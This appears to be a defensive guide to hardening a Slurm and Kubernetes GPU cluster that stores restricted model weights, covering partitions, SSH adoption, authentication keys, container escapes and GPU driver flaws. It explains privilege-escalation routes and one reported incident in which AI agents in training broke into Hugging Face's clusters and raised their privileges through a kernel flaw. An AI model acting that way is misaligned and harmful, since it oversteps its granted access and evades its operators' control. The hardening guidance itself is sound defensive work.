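sacctmgr -i add user ben account=eval defaultaccount=eval

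sacctmgr -i add qos restricted
sacctmgr -i modify account where name=pretrain set qos=normal,restricted defaultqos=normal
```

The last two lines create a quality of service (QoS) and make it available to the pretraining account, whose users inherit it. A QoS is a named set of limits and priorities that a user can request for a job.

People who belong to several accounts tend to forget to name one, and their jobs then run under the default. GSI's *Slurm* (2019), a set of administration notes from a German physics laboratory, describes a fix in which administrators create an account called `none` that cannot run jobs and make it the default for these users. They then get an error until they choose a real account.

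### Making the controller enforce the records

The `AccountingStorageEnforce` setting makes Slurm enforce the records. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes its options. With `associations`, the controller refuses jobs from anyone who has no matching association. Adding `limits` applies the limits attached to associations, and adding `qos` requires every job to have a valid QoS. The operators should create all 200 users before they turn on enforcement, since anyone they miss will be unable to run jobs.

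With enforcement on, Slurm immediately cancels every running and pending job that belongs to an association when an operator deletes it. This is useful when someone has stolen an account, but it also means that an operator tidying up Ana's records can kill a training run on 512 GPUs. Lowering a limit leaves running jobs alone.

Setting a default QoS does not stop users from requesting a different one. In the mailing-list thread *enforce Qos to users* (2025), an administrator found that users could avoid the tight limits of their default QoS this way. The site enforced associations and limits but not `qos`, and a reply from another site showed a configuration that enforced all three. Administrators also need to trim the list of QoS names available to each association. On the example cluster, only the `pretrain` account has `restricted` on its list.

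### A restricted partition

The relevant part of `slurm.conf` for the example cluster looks like this. It leaves out the hardware descriptions and the authentication settings.

```ini
AccountingStorageType=accounting_storage/slurmdbd
AccountingStorageHost=slurmdb
AccountingStorageEnforce=associations,limits,qos
EnforcePartLimits=ALL

ProctrackType=proctrack/cgroup
TaskPlugin=task/cgroup,task/affinity
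PrologFlags=Contain
DisableRootJobs=YES
PrivateData=jobs,usage,users

PartitionName=general Nodes=gpu[001-064] Default=YES MaxTime=2-00:00:00
PartitionName=pretrain Nodes=gpu[065-128] MaxTime=30-00:00:00 AllowAccounts=pretrain AllowGroups=pretraining AllowQos=restricted
```

A job has to meet all three conditions on the last line. Its Slurm account must be `pretrain` or a subaccount of it, its owner must belong to the Linux group `pretraining`, and it must use the QoS `restricted`. The account and group rules are both needed because different people control them. Someone who can edit Slurm's database can add a friend to the `pretrain` account, but the friend can't use the partition until someone also adds them to `pretraining` in the identity provider.

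Changes to group membership can take time to affect partition access. According to Debian's copy of the Slurm 24.11 *slurm.conf* manual, the controller keeps its own list of the user IDs that may use each partition. It rebuilds the list when an operator restarts or reconfigures it, or sets `AllowGroups` again. The `GroupUpdateTime` setting adds a periodic refresh, every ten minutes by default. After removing someone from the group, an operator can run `scontrol reconfigure` to update the list without waiting for the next refresh.

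A failed lookup can also keep out legitimate group members. *AllowGroups for Partition not working* (Leopold, 2023) describes a member whom Slurm refused even after a reconfigure and a fresh login. In a case like that, it's worth checking that the controller's machine can look up the group, because the lookup can work on a login node and still fail on the controller.

A node can belong to several partitions. If the operators had written `Nodes=ALL` for `general`, the `pretrain` line would still keep Ben out of that partition, but he could run jobs on the same nodes through `general`.

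### Testing it with two users

Jobs run as the Linux root user skip the group and QoS rules, so an operator who tests as root learns nothing about them. These commands run the test as Ana, who should get in, and as Ben, an evaluator, who shouldn't:

```bash
sudo -u ana srun -p pretrain -A pretrain --qos=restricted --gpus=1 --time=5 id
sudo -u ben srun -p pretrain -A eval --qos=normal --gpus=1 --time=5 id
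```

Ana's job prints her user ID and groups on the GPU node, which are worth comparing with those on the login node. Ben's request should fail at once with a message about his group or account, because `EnforcePartLimits=ALL` is set. Without this setting, Slurm may accept the job and leave it pending forever.

Ben's request breaks three rules, so his refusal shows only that at least one of them works. The account rule causes the most trouble in practice, and a temporary partition can test it alone:

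```bash
scontrol create PartitionName=acct-test Nodes=gpu001 AllowAccounts=pretrain
sudo -u ben srun -p acct-test -A eval --gpus=1 --time=5 id
scontrol delete PartitionName=acct-test
```

This time the expected error is "Invalid account or account/partition combination specified".

### A partition that let everyone in

daijiangkuicgo (2024), in *Why AllowAccounts not work in slurm-23.11.6*, reported a failure of exactly this test. A partition had `AllowAccounts=sunlabc5hpc,root`. A user whose only association was with an account called `c010637_bank` could still run jobs there, and changing `EnforcePartLimits` made no difference. Four months later another administrator, shaobo liu, joined the thread with the same symptom, and the configuration posted there had association enforcement turned on.

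Laura Hild, another member of the mailing list, suggested a cause to shaobo liu, whose partition had `AllowAccounts=root`. `AllowAccounts` includes subaccounts, so if `root` is the top of the account tree, the partition would be open to everyone with an association. The first administrator's `AllowAccounts` list also contained `root`, so the same explanation fits there.

Neither administrator confirmed this explanation, but it is very likely right because it fits both configurations. A third participant, Paul Raines, also had `AllowAccounts` working on version 23.11.3, so the setting was not simply broken in the 23 series, contrary to what shaobo liu suspected. If the aim was to let the administrators in, naming an account that only they belong to would have worked.

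The rule used to be different. In January 2021, Andrus and Fulcomer (2021), in *Parent account in AllowAccounts*, told a mailing list member that the setting had no inheritance and that every account needed its own entry. A site with an old configuration may therefore have a partition that began admitting more accounts after an upgrade, even though nobody edited its list. An operator can see who falls under each listed account by running `sacctmgr show associations tree format=account%30,user`.

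*AllowAccounts not being obeyed* (mmarkoc, 2024) reports a similar problem with a different cause. The site had created Slurm users only for people who needed its restricted partitions, and had left association enforcement off. Under version 22.05.9, Slurm kept everyone else out of those partitions. After an upgrade to 23.02.7, some users with no association to the allowed accounts got in, and the administrator reproduced the change on a test machine. The ticket contains no diagnosis from SchedMD. In a mailing list reply to Markoc (2024), Rob Groner said that the restriction held when he tested the same version, and warned that a site's own submission filter can change a job's account before the check. The administrator knew that enforcing associations might fix the problem but didn't want to create records for everybody. For a partition that matters, it is better to create the records and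 to repeat the two-user test after every upgrade.

### What the partition does not protect

Slurm accounts, partitions and QoS control who may use which nodes and for how long. They don't affect file access, which the node's kernel checks by user ID and groups once a job starts.

Restricting a partition does not by itself protect checkpoints, which have to be protected by file permissions and the storage system. Suppose everyone can read a checkpoint directory of the restricted model. Ben can't submit to `pretrain`, but the nodes in `general` mount the same filesystem, so he can submit a job there and read the weights.

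Charging a job to a different Slurm account doesn't reduce the user's access to files. If Ana submits a job under `proj-vision` to the `general` partition, it still runs with her user ID and all her groups, and it can read the restricted weights. An AI agent that submits jobs through her login has the same file access, even if the operators have given it its own Slurm account for billing, so it needs its own Linux user.

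This is also why the configuration uses the group `pretraining` for the partition and keeps the separate group for the restricted weights out of `slurm.conf`, so that someone can use the GPUs without having access to the weights.

The arrangement depends on Slurm giving each process the right group numbers. In 2026 this could fail in `sbcast`, the command that copies a file to all the nodes of a job. Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* describes a flaw that let a user alter the list of supplementary groups sent with the copy, and so write to a path normally closed to that user. The flaw allowed only writing, but a user who replaced a script that the pretraining team runs could make the script read the team's files. SchedMD (2026) announced the fix on 2 September, and the release notice by Wickberg (2026) lists it with several others. Sites need version 26.05.4, 25.11.8 or 25.05.9 to get these fixes.

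Linux distributions often apply such fixes to older versions, so Slurm's version number alone doesn't always show whether an installation is vulnerable. Debian's package 24.11.5-4+deb13u1 contains the fix, although 24.11.5 is older than all three releases. Debian's tracker still lists the package for Debian 12 as vulnerable.

### Coordinators, Operators and Administrators

Slurm has three levels above an ordinary user. SchedMD's *User Permissions* sets out their powers:

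| Level | Powers | On the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| User | Submits jobs and manages them | Researchers |
| Coordinator | Adds users and subaccounts to one account, changes limits there, cancels or requeues its jobs | Project leads |
| Operator | Edits any database record, appoints other Operators, sees hidden information, manages reservations | Most of the 15 cluster operators |
| Administrator | Has all Operator powers and can change anything on the controller as if root | Two or three of the 15 |

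A coordinator can add users to the account and cancel any job in it, but can't raise limits above those of the parent account. Coordinators make sense for the 25 projects, where the worst outcome is some wasted GPU time, but the `pretrain` account is better without one.

A Slurm Operator can add anyone to any account. The Linux group on the partition line therefore matters, because it is the only condition an Operator can't meet by changing Slurm's database. An Administrator can remove that condition.

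These commands appoint a coordinator and an Operator, and list the Administrators:

```bash
sacctmgr -i add coordinator account=proj-vision names=dana
sacctmgr -i modify user where name=eli set adminlevel=operator
sacctmgr show user withassoc format=user,adminlevel where adminlevel=admin
```

Two flaws have let coordinators and Operators exceed their privileges. In 2025 SchedMD announced that a coordinator could promote a user to Administrator. Versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8 and 23.11.11 fix this. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 4.2 out of 10, which seems low for a site where 25 project leads are coordinators. The September 2026 releases fixed a related flaw, CVE-2026-65140, that let an Operator alter Administrators' accounts. Whoever runs an unpatched cluster should treat every affected coordinator or Operator as an Administrator.

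A site can also avoid handing out these levels. On the Graz cluster, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues put changes such as adding a project member or granting SSH access into an approval queue. A web service records the request, somebody approves it and gives a reason, and a separate program makes the change. The web service holds no cluster credentials, so breaking into it doesn't directly give an attacker control of Slurm. The program that makes the changes does hold credentials, so it should have the same protection as an Administrator's account.

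### SSH to GPU nodes

Researchers like to log in to a node where their job is running to check memory use or find out why the job has stalled. But if they can use SSH to reach any node at any time, they can bypass the partition rules by running programs there without submitting a job.

Slurm can restrict SSH logins to compute nodes with pam_slurm_adopt, a module for PAM, the Linux system of pluggable login checks. When a user connects to a node by SSH, the module checks whether they have a job running there. If they do, it attaches their session to the job, so that the job's resource limits apply and Slurm ends the session when the job ends. Otherwise, it refuses the connection.

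SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* requires `PrologFlags=Contain` and the two cgroup plugins shown in the configuration above. `Contain` has to be in place before the module goes live, because the module can't attach anyone to a job that started without it. The module then goes last in the list of account checks for SSH, after any included files such as `password-auth`:

```text
account  required  pam_slurm_adopt.so
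```

Most problems come from the order of the lines in the PAM configuration. If an earlier line is marked `sufficient` and succeeds, PAM stops before it reaches the Slurm check, pam_slurm_adopt. SchedMD's example disables such a line for pam_localuser. It also disables pam_systemd, which conflicts with pam_slurm_adopt by moving the session to a different cgroup.

SchedMD suggests putting a hyphen at the start of the module's line if Slurm's files are on a shared filesystem. With the hyphen, PAM skips the module if it can't find it, so administrators aren't locked out while the filesystem is down, but users aren't checked for a job either. On the `pretrain` nodes, it is safer to install the module on the local disk and leave out the hyphen.

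SSH's configuration and `slurm.conf` each have a setting named UsePAM, and the two are unrelated but easy to confuse. The SSH setting must be on. Nielsen (2025), who runs a Slurm cluster at the Technical University of Denmark, strongly warns against turning on the setting in `slurm.conf`, although some online advice recommends it. Nielsen was answering an administrator whose test user couldn't log in to a node despite having a job there. The log showed that pam_sss, a different module earlier in the list, had refused the login, so a good first step is to check the log for the name of the module that refused.

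Some limits remain even when the setup is right:

- The module always admits root, before it looks at Slurm at all.
- If a user has several jobs on a node and the module can't tell which one the connection came from, it picks the newest. Under the current version of control groups, that just means the highest job number.
- Multi-factor authentication and similar login methods may break the attachment to the job.

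Administrators who log in under their own names need an exception, usually through a second module called pam_access. If pam_access is listed first, their sessions bypass Slurm. If it is listed second, Slurm attaches the session to a job when the administrator has one, and pam_access allows the login when they don't.

### Limiting a job to its own GPUs

When a user requests one GPU on a node that has eight, Slurm by default sets an environment variable that specifies which GPU the program should use. The program can ignore or overwrite that variable and use all eight GPUs, including those running other users' jobs.

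Control groups, or cgroups, are a Linux kernel feature that limits what a set of processes can use. Slurm puts each job into its own. To make the kernel block the other GPUs, the operators need one more line in a separate file, `cgroup.conf`:

```ini
ConstrainDevices=yes
```

Slurm also needs the device file for each GPU, which it can detect automatically on NVIDIA hardware with `AutoDetect=nvml` in `gres.conf`. Running `nvidia-smi -L` in a one-GPU job tests whether the kernel is enforcing the limit. `nvidia-smi` ignores `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`, so it lists one GPU if the limit is enforced and all eight of the node's GPUs if it isn't.

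The limit covers only processes that descend from the job. If a job starts a container through the node's Docker service, the container descends from that service and runs outside the job's control group. That is one reason to give researchers rootless container tools instead, as Graz does.

### What other users can see, and scripts that run as root

On a default Slurm cluster, any user can list every job with its name, owner and working directory. A curious colleague who sees a job called `ckpt-export` with a path under the restricted model's directory knows where to look. Setting `PrivateData=jobs,usage,users` hides these details from ordinary users. If a site keeps its records through slurmdbd, Slurm's database service, some of the `PrivateData` options in `slurm.conf` don't cover past jobs. Operators then have to set `PrivateData` in `slurmdbd.conf` too, which is easy to forget.

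`AllowGroups` hides a partition from people outside the group by default, but Debian's manual cautions against relying on this because anyone who asks for the partition or one of its jobs by name can still see the details.

Slurm can also store each batch job's script and environment variables in the accounting database, using the flags `job_script` and `job_env` respectively. These records are valuable evidence after an incident, but researchers often put storage keys and access tokens in environment variables, so `job_env` copies those secrets into the database. A site can keep the scripts as evidence by turning on `job_script` alone and telling users not to write secrets into them.

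Prolog scripts need the strictest protection of all the files here because they normally run as root on each node before a job. `slurm.conf` can name a whole directory, such as `/etc/slurm/prolog.d/*`, and Slurm runs every script in it. Anyone who can add a file to that directory can therefore run code as root on every GPU node. If the configuration is on a shared filesystem, that filesystem's administrators can do so too. The directory should belong to root, and no research group should be able to write to it or to any program that the scripts call.

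Many prologs do things that don't need root, such as setting environment variables. Those belong in a TaskProlog, which runs as the user. If a prolog fails, Slurm takes the node out of service until someone checks it.

### The keys behind every request

With MUNGE, Slurm's default authentication method, the credential that identifies Ana to the controller typically expires after five minutes. Every node has a copy of the secret key that protects the credential, and that key doesn't expire.

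Slurm's own method, `auth/slurm`, works in much the same way, using a key shared between machines but no separate service. Under either method, someone who copies the key from one node, in any partition, can create a valid credential for any user on the cluster. A thief who takes the key from a node in `general` can submit a job as Ana, and the job will pass every rule on the `pretrain` line and read the weights with her permissions. `DisableRootJobs=YES` blocks jobs submitted as root, but the thief doesn't need to submit as root to get the weights.

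Exposure of the key became a practical problem in February 2026. In *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, Wickberg (2026), who by then directed Slurm development at NVIDIA, told sites that a flaw in the MUNGE service could expose the key, and advised treating it like a flaw that gives local users root. MUNGE 0.5.18 fixes the flaw, and several administrators in the thread reported installing the update on running clusters without losing jobs.

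Replacing the key is much harder. According to Wickberg, a MUNGE key can't be changed safely while the cluster is running, and sites that patched promptly didn't need to change it. At least one site still decided to do so at its next scheduled maintenance. A few hours' downtime to change the key seems reasonable for a cluster that stores the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model.

If the operators of the example cluster have good reason to think that someone copied the key, they have to stop the cluster immediately, put a new key on every machine and restart. They also can't trust the job history since the exposure, because a forged job appears in it under the victim's name. It is safest to assume that the thief could read any file that any user could.

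Clusters that used `auth/slurm` were not affected by the MUNGE flaw, but Wickberg advised against switching in response, because a site can't safely change its authentication method while jobs are running. A new cluster doesn't have this constraint, and one advantage of choosing `auth/slurm` is that, since version 24.05, it can accept several keys at once, so operators can introduce a new key before they retire the old one.

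JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), the third option, supplement the other two. A JWT is a signed statement of who someone is, with an expiry time, and it suits programs that submit jobs over the web. Only the machines that run slurmctld and slurmdbd need the signing key, and Debian's manual advises against putting it anywhere else. Root access to a GPU node therefore doesn't expose the key.

Whoever holds a token can act as its user until it expires. Operators can use `max_token_lifespan` to set a maximum lifetime, or `disable_token_creation` to stop ordinary users from creating tokens. They can also have Slurm accept tokens from an outside identity provider. Slurm then needs only the provider's public keys, and by default it stops issuing its own tokens. Short-lived tokens suit an AI agent that submits jobs, provided they name the agent's own Linux user.

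### Slurm inside Kubernetes

Some sites want both Slurm's job queue and Kubernetes' machine management. They can run Slurm's services as Kubernetes pods using Slinky (from Slurm's developers), SUNK (from the cloud provider CoreWeave) or Soperator (from the cloud provider Nebius). Researchers log in to a login pod and submit jobs with `sbatch` as usual. The jobs run inside long-lived worker pods, each of which runs `slurmd`.

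This gives Kubernetes administrators more control over Slurm than Slurm's own administrators have. They can open a command line in the controller's pod, change its configuration or replace its container image. Slurm's authentication key is normally stored in a Kubernetes Secret, so anyone who can read Secrets or create pods in the Secret's namespace can obtain the key and submit jobs as any researcher. On the example cluster, Slurm therefore needs its own namespace, where no researcher can create pods or Jobs, whatever roles they have elsewhere.

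Slurm administrators have no formal power over Kubernetes, but they may have some in practice. The worker pods need extensive privileges because slurmd has to switch between users and manage control groups. A prolog script runs as root inside these pods, and root in a privileged pod can easily gain root on the node. If the node also runs pods from other namespaces, whoever controls the prolog can reach those too.

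Kubernetes checks don't apply to individual Slurm jobs. A worker pod starts once and then runs for weeks, and the jobs inside it don't go through the API server. RBAC and admission policies therefore can't treat Ana's job differently from Ben's, and the Kubernetes audit log doesn't record either job. The operators still need all of the Slurm configuration above, and they need Slurm's own records to find out who ran what.

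Slinky and SUNK can also let Slurm schedule ordinary Kubernetes pods, so that Slurm jobs and pods share one queue. Operators should find out who chooses the Slurm account that a pod runs under. If the pod's author can put any account name in the manifest, an admission policy has to check it. The pod's access to files depends on its user ID, regardless of its Slurm account.

User IDs need more attention when Slurm runs in pods than on ordinary machines. If Ana has user ID 5012 in the login pod and Ben has 5012 in a worker pod, the storage system treats them as the same user. Creating users by hand inside pods makes such conflicts more likely, because those users disappear when Kubernetes rebuilds a pod from its image.

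Most sites have every pod look users up in a central directory, usually through SSSD, a service that fetches Linux accounts from it. Graz does the same on its ordinary Slurm nodes. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues rejected a cached mode for the directory because it delayed changes of group membership by minutes to hours. During that delay, a user whose access to the weights had been revoked could still read them.

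In Soperator, all nodes instead share one root filesystem, including the files that list users and groups, so a user created once has the same user ID on every node. But anyone who becomes root in that shared environment can edit those files for the whole cluster and add themselves to the group allowed to read the weights.

A third option, available with `auth/slurm`, is `use_client_ids`, which lets Slurm take a user's details from the credential, so the worker pods don't need a directory. The worker pods then trust whatever the login pod reported, which makes root access to the login pod more useful to an attacker.

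Whichever method a site chooses, ordinary Kubernetes pods that mount the same storage must take their numeric user IDs from the same source. Operators should never reassign a departed researcher's ID, because the new user would own all the files that researcher left behind.

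## Keeping users from becoming root on a GPU node

Slurm's partition rules and Kubernetes' RBAC both depend on a researcher's job running as an ordinary user on the GPU node. If she becomes root there, she can bypass most of these controls, and file permissions no longer keep her from the restricted weights. Operators give some users root, and others can get it through a careless configuration or a flaw in the kernel, the GPU driver or the container software.

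### What root on one node gives

Root can read the memory of every process on the node. During Ana's training run, that memory holds her storage keys and any weights moving to or from the GPUs. Root can also copy the contents of GPU memory by attaching a debugger to her program or changing the code it loads.

The amount of the model in a node's GPU memory depends on the job. If Ana's run splits the 800 GB evenly over its 64 nodes, each node holds about 12.5 GB of weights. When Ben evaluates the finished model, all 800 GB can be on one node.

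The shared filesystem is usually an easier target for an intruder with root on a node. Many storage servers deny special rights to a node's root user (NFS calls this root squashing), but root can still switch to another user's ID and open that user's checkpoints, even if that user has no job on the node. To prevent this, the storage system must require separate proof of each user's identity or make the directory unavailable on that node.

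Root can also read the credentials on the node, which include Slurm's shared key, the kubelet's certificate, and the tokens of every pod running there. With the Slurm key, root can submit jobs as any user. Kubernetes limits each kubelet to the Secrets used by pods on its own node, so the damage depends on which pods run there. Storage and monitoring add-ons often run one pod on every node. If such an add-on's service account can read Secrets throughout the cluster, root on any of the 128 nodes can read them too.

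### Root that operators have granted

A narrow `sudo` rule can give a user full root access. Researchers who want to install a library often ask to run the package manager with `sudo`, but it runs packages' installation scripts as root, so anyone who can supply a package can run any command as root. Researchers can install libraries without `sudo` by using container images or personal Python environments.

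Some researchers want root to profile their code, because NVIDIA's driver restricts the GPU's performance counters to administrators by default. Operators can give all users access with the driver option `NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers=0`. This is reasonable on nodes that run one job at a time, but on shared nodes the counters could reveal information about other users' jobs.

Membership in the Linux group `docker` is equivalent to root access. The Docker service runs as root, and any member of the group can use it to start a container that mounts the node's whole disk. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues therefore rejected Docker for user jobs in Graz. They still use it for their model servers, so the service account that starts those servers and anyone who can change the launch commands effectively have root access on the nodes.

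Shared administrator keys are worse because they work on every host. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of companies that rent out GPU clusters. One provider had a single infrastructure key that gave root access to all of its hosts without a password. Someone who stole one administrator's laptop could take over such a cluster, and the login records would not show whose copy of the key was used.

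These commands show most of the root access that operators have granted on a node:

```bash
getent group docker sudo wheel
sudo grep -rhv '^\s*\(#\|$\)' /etc/sudoers /etc/sudoers.d
sudo cat /root/.ssh/authorized_keys
```

They miss `sudo` rules that come from a central directory. `sudo -l -U ben` includes those, but only for one user at a time.

### Root through configuration

A privileged container can use all the node's devices, including its disks, so root inside it is effectively root on the node. A container that mounts the node's root directory or the container runtime's control socket is no safer. The Baseline and Restricted levels of Kubernetes' Pod Security Standards block these settings, but only in namespaces where operators enforce them.

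In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents gained administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters, none of which had an admission policy that rejected privileged pods or pods that mounted host directories. An administrator can delete an ordinary policy, so one might not have stopped the agents for long, but deleting it would have left a conspicuous entry in the audit log.

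### One kernel under every container

A container is a group of ordinary processes whose view of the machine the kernel restricts. Linux namespaces, which are unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces, give the container its own process list, network interfaces and mounted files. Control groups limit the memory, processor time and devices it can use. The runtime, the program that starts containers, usually also removes some of root's capabilities and adds a seccomp filter that blocks system calls (requests to the kernel) the container shouldn't need.

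The kernel enforces all these restrictions, and every container on the node shares it. A program that exploits a flaw to run its own code in the kernel can escape its container and reach all the others. A hostile package in `eval-open` could use such a flaw to read the memory of a pretraining pod on the same node.

Attackers keep exploiting kernel flaws long after fixes are released. In June 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old kernel flaw. iThome's *容器逃逸*, a news page on container escapes, lists this flaw among its cases. AI agents can exploit kernel flaws too. Nanos and colleagues report that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had also raised their privileges inside OpenAI's research environment, partly through a recent, publicly known kernel flaw. OpenAI detected this on 19 July, perhaps eleven days after it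 began.

### What GPU support adds

A GPU job also needs NVIDIA's driver, part of which runs inside the kernel. Programs send commands to the driver through device files such as `/dev/nvidia0`, and the driver must correctly interpret a large and complicated set of them. Seccomp is little help because it can't examine most of the data a program passes to the driver.

The container needs those device files and a set of libraries that match the node's driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them as the container starts, using hooks, which are programs that the runtime runs at fixed points in a container's life. The hooks run with the host's privileges because an ordinary container couldn't make these changes to itself. On Kubernetes, administrators often install the driver and the toolkit with NVIDIA's GPU Operator.

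### CVE-2025-23266

The security company Wiz found that one of these hooks accepted environment variables from the container image. Such variables can change which code a program loads, so whoever built the image could run their own code inside the hook, as root on the node. Letting someone without privileges control a privileged program's settings is an old kind of mistake. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* rates the severity 9.0 out of 10.

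An attacker without an account on the cluster can exploit the flaw if a researcher there runs a malicious image from a public registry, whether or not the node is reachable from the internet. Wiz estimated that the flaw could affect thousands of organisations, because managed GPU services at all the major cloud providers use the toolkit.

The flaw affects toolkit versions up to and including 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in CDI mode, one of the toolkit's ways of adding devices. Version 1.17.8 fixes it. Wiz also lists the GPU Operator as affected up to and including 25.3.1, but its upgrade instructions imply that 25.3.1 already includes the fixed toolkit. Checking the toolkit version on the node avoids having to decide. Operators who can't upgrade immediately can turn off the vulnerable hook in `/etc/nvidia-container-toolkit/config.toml`. This works for the runtime's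 legacy mode:

```ini
[features]
disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook = true
```

The toolkit had serious flaws before and after this one. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned of CVE-2024-0132, a race condition in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. iThome reported that the first fix was incomplete. After the fix for a follow-up flaw, CVE-2025-23359, the toolkit by default no longer mounts a container's own CUDA compatibility libraries in the default library path, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another race condition, CVE-2026-24260, with a severity score of 8.5.

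### Still exploitable in 2026

The fix for CVE-2025-23266 had been out for at least nine months when Nanos and colleagues began testing 25 providers in April 2026. The container escape still worked at several. It gave the testers root on the virtual machine that hosted the container. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine, which may have protected the providers' other customers. On the example cluster, where containers run directly on the physical nodes, the same escape would have given root on the node.

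Other components were out of date too. One low-rated provider ran Docker Engine 29.1.3, which is vulnerable to CVE-2026-41567. This flaw can let a hostile container run code as root on the host when someone copies files with `docker cp`. Microsoft Azure, which is rated far higher, passed the toolkit check on Kubernetes but had a GPU driver below the minimum version.

An operator can run a free tool, with `cmax audit security`, to compare a node's software versions with a list of minimum versions that is updated daily. The tool can also check for CVE-2025-23266 by starting a test container and looking for evidence that the hook loaded code from it. This check runs code as root if the node is vulnerable, so it belongs on a drained node.

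### Newer driver flaws and minimum versions

The GPU driver has had far more flaws than the toolkit. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver across Windows and Linux. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 63 of them as rated high. In November, researchers disclosed two more flaws, NvRoot and ForgePtr, in the open-source version of NVIDIA's kernel modules.

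The newest driver vulnerability is CVE-2026-65152, which NVIDIA disclosed on 7 December with a severity of 8.8. *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026) explains that a user without administrator rights can alter memory that the driver shares with the host and should keep read-only. The attacker needs access to the GPU's device files, and every GPU job has that access.

NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed on 6 December that an attacker had used a GPU driver flaw to reach a container. The company later found malicious code on some of its hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* notes that NHN Cloud has named neither the flaw nor the driver version, and hasn't explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. The breach is a reason to patch drivers quickly, but until NHN Cloud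 explains that step, it isn't evidence that virtual machine isolation failed.

NVIDIA and others describe most driver flaws as "local", meaning that the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. In the forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for GPU servers with no outside connection asks whether they have to patch a local flaw. Shared clusters do need the patch, because submitting a job gives a user the local access that the attack requires.

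As of 7 December 2026, anything older than the versions in this table has a known serious flaw:

| Component | Minimum version | Flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Linux GPU driver, 580 branch | 580.196.11 | CVE-2026-65152 |
| Linux GPU driver, 595 branch | 595.112.13 | CVE-2026-65152 |
| Linux GPU driver, 620 branch | 620.73.04 (620.70.10 for Tesla cards) | CVE-2026-65152 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1.19.1 | CVE-2026-24260 |
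| NVIDIA GPU Operator | Any after 26.3.1 | CVE-2026-24260 |
| Docker Engine | 29.5.1 | CVE-2026-41567 |

The toolkit version comes from Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* and the GPU Operator version from Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). The kernel has no single minimum version because distributions add fixes to older versions, so operators should install their distribution's latest security update and reboot.

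The software versions that a vendor has tested together can be older than these. For example, NVIDIA's release notes for its SuperPOD clusters list toolkit 1.19.1, which is recent enough, but driver 595.91.07, which is too old.

A driver update takes effect only when the node reloads the kernel module, usually at a reboot. These commands show the versions in use:

```bash
cat /proc/driver/nvidia/version
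nvidia-ctk --version
uname -r
```

### Stronger isolation

Patching fixes only known flaws, so operators can also limit the damage from undiscovered ones by running the container software with fewer privileges or putting another barrier between the job and the node's kernel.

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | GPU support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enroot with Pyxis, Apptainer | Users gaining root through a container service | Little speed, some convenience | Good |
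| Linux user namespaces | Root in the container acting as root on the node | Problems with some shared filesystems | Usually works, needs testing |
| gVisor | Most direct attacks on the kernel | Slow system calls and file access | Certain drivers and GPU models only |
| Kata Containers | Kernel and driver flaws giving root on the node | Memory, start-up time, complex setup | Good for whole GPUs, harder for parts |
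| Confidential computing | Root on the node reading the job's memory | Slower transfers to the GPU | Recent data-centre GPUs |

Enroot runs containers entirely as the user who starts them, and Pyxis is a plugin that lets Slurm launch them. Enroot has no root service that users can send commands to, and the code that sets up the GPU runs with the user's permissions. If that code had a flaw like CVE-2025-23266, a hostile image could do only what the user can already do, which includes reading the user's files. A job could still exploit flaws in the kernel or GPU driver, because it uses both directly.

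Apptainer, a container tool common in scientific computing, works in a similar way. Some installations include a helper program that always runs as root. Operators who don't need its features should install the version without it.

A user namespace is a kernel feature that maps user IDs inside a container to different ones outside, so a program can be root in its container but unprivileged on the node. Kubernetes uses one for pods that set `hostUsers: false`. This would not have been enough against CVE-2025-23266, because the vulnerable hook ran outside the container. The feature also requires support from each filesystem the pod mounts, which NFS and several parallel filesystems lack, so pods that need the shared checkpoints may be unable to use it.

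gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the node. It is an ordinary program that handles most of the container's system calls itself. Young and colleagues measured the cost in 2019 and found that system calls took 2.2 times as long and opening files 216 times as long. Google has since changed how gVisor handles files, and a training job spends most of its time computing on the GPU, so these numbers overstate the cost for many AI workloads. A data loader that opens millions of small files may still suffer.

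For GPU jobs, gVisor passes approved commands to the node's real driver, so a flaw in one of those commands remains exploitable. gVisor also has to support each driver version before a site can use it, which can delay an urgent driver update. gVisor is better suited to short single-node jobs that run untrusted code, such as programs written by a model during an evaluation, than to pretraining over a fast network.

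Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Operators can assign whole GPUs to the virtual machine and run the driver inside it, so an attacker who exploits a driver flaw gets root in the virtual machine, not on the node. Wiz advises against relying on containers alone to isolate tenants and recommends at least one strong barrier of this kind between them. The GPU runs at close to its usual speed because the virtual machine uses the hardware directly. However, the virtual machine takes longer to start than an ordinary container and needs its own memory. Connecting several GPUs and the RDMA network also takes careful setup, which is simplest when a job uses all eight GPUs on the node.

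How the virtual machine reaches storage matters as much as the barrier. Root inside the virtual machine can reach only one directory if that is all the node shares with it. But if the machine mounts the whole cluster filesystem for speed, root can take Ana's user ID and read the checkpoints, as root on an ordinary node could.

Sites that divide one GPU between virtual machines also have to trust NVIDIA's vGPU manager, which runs on the host. The September bulletins included a flaw rated 9.9 for severity in its Linux version, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). Assigning whole GPUs avoids the need for this manager.

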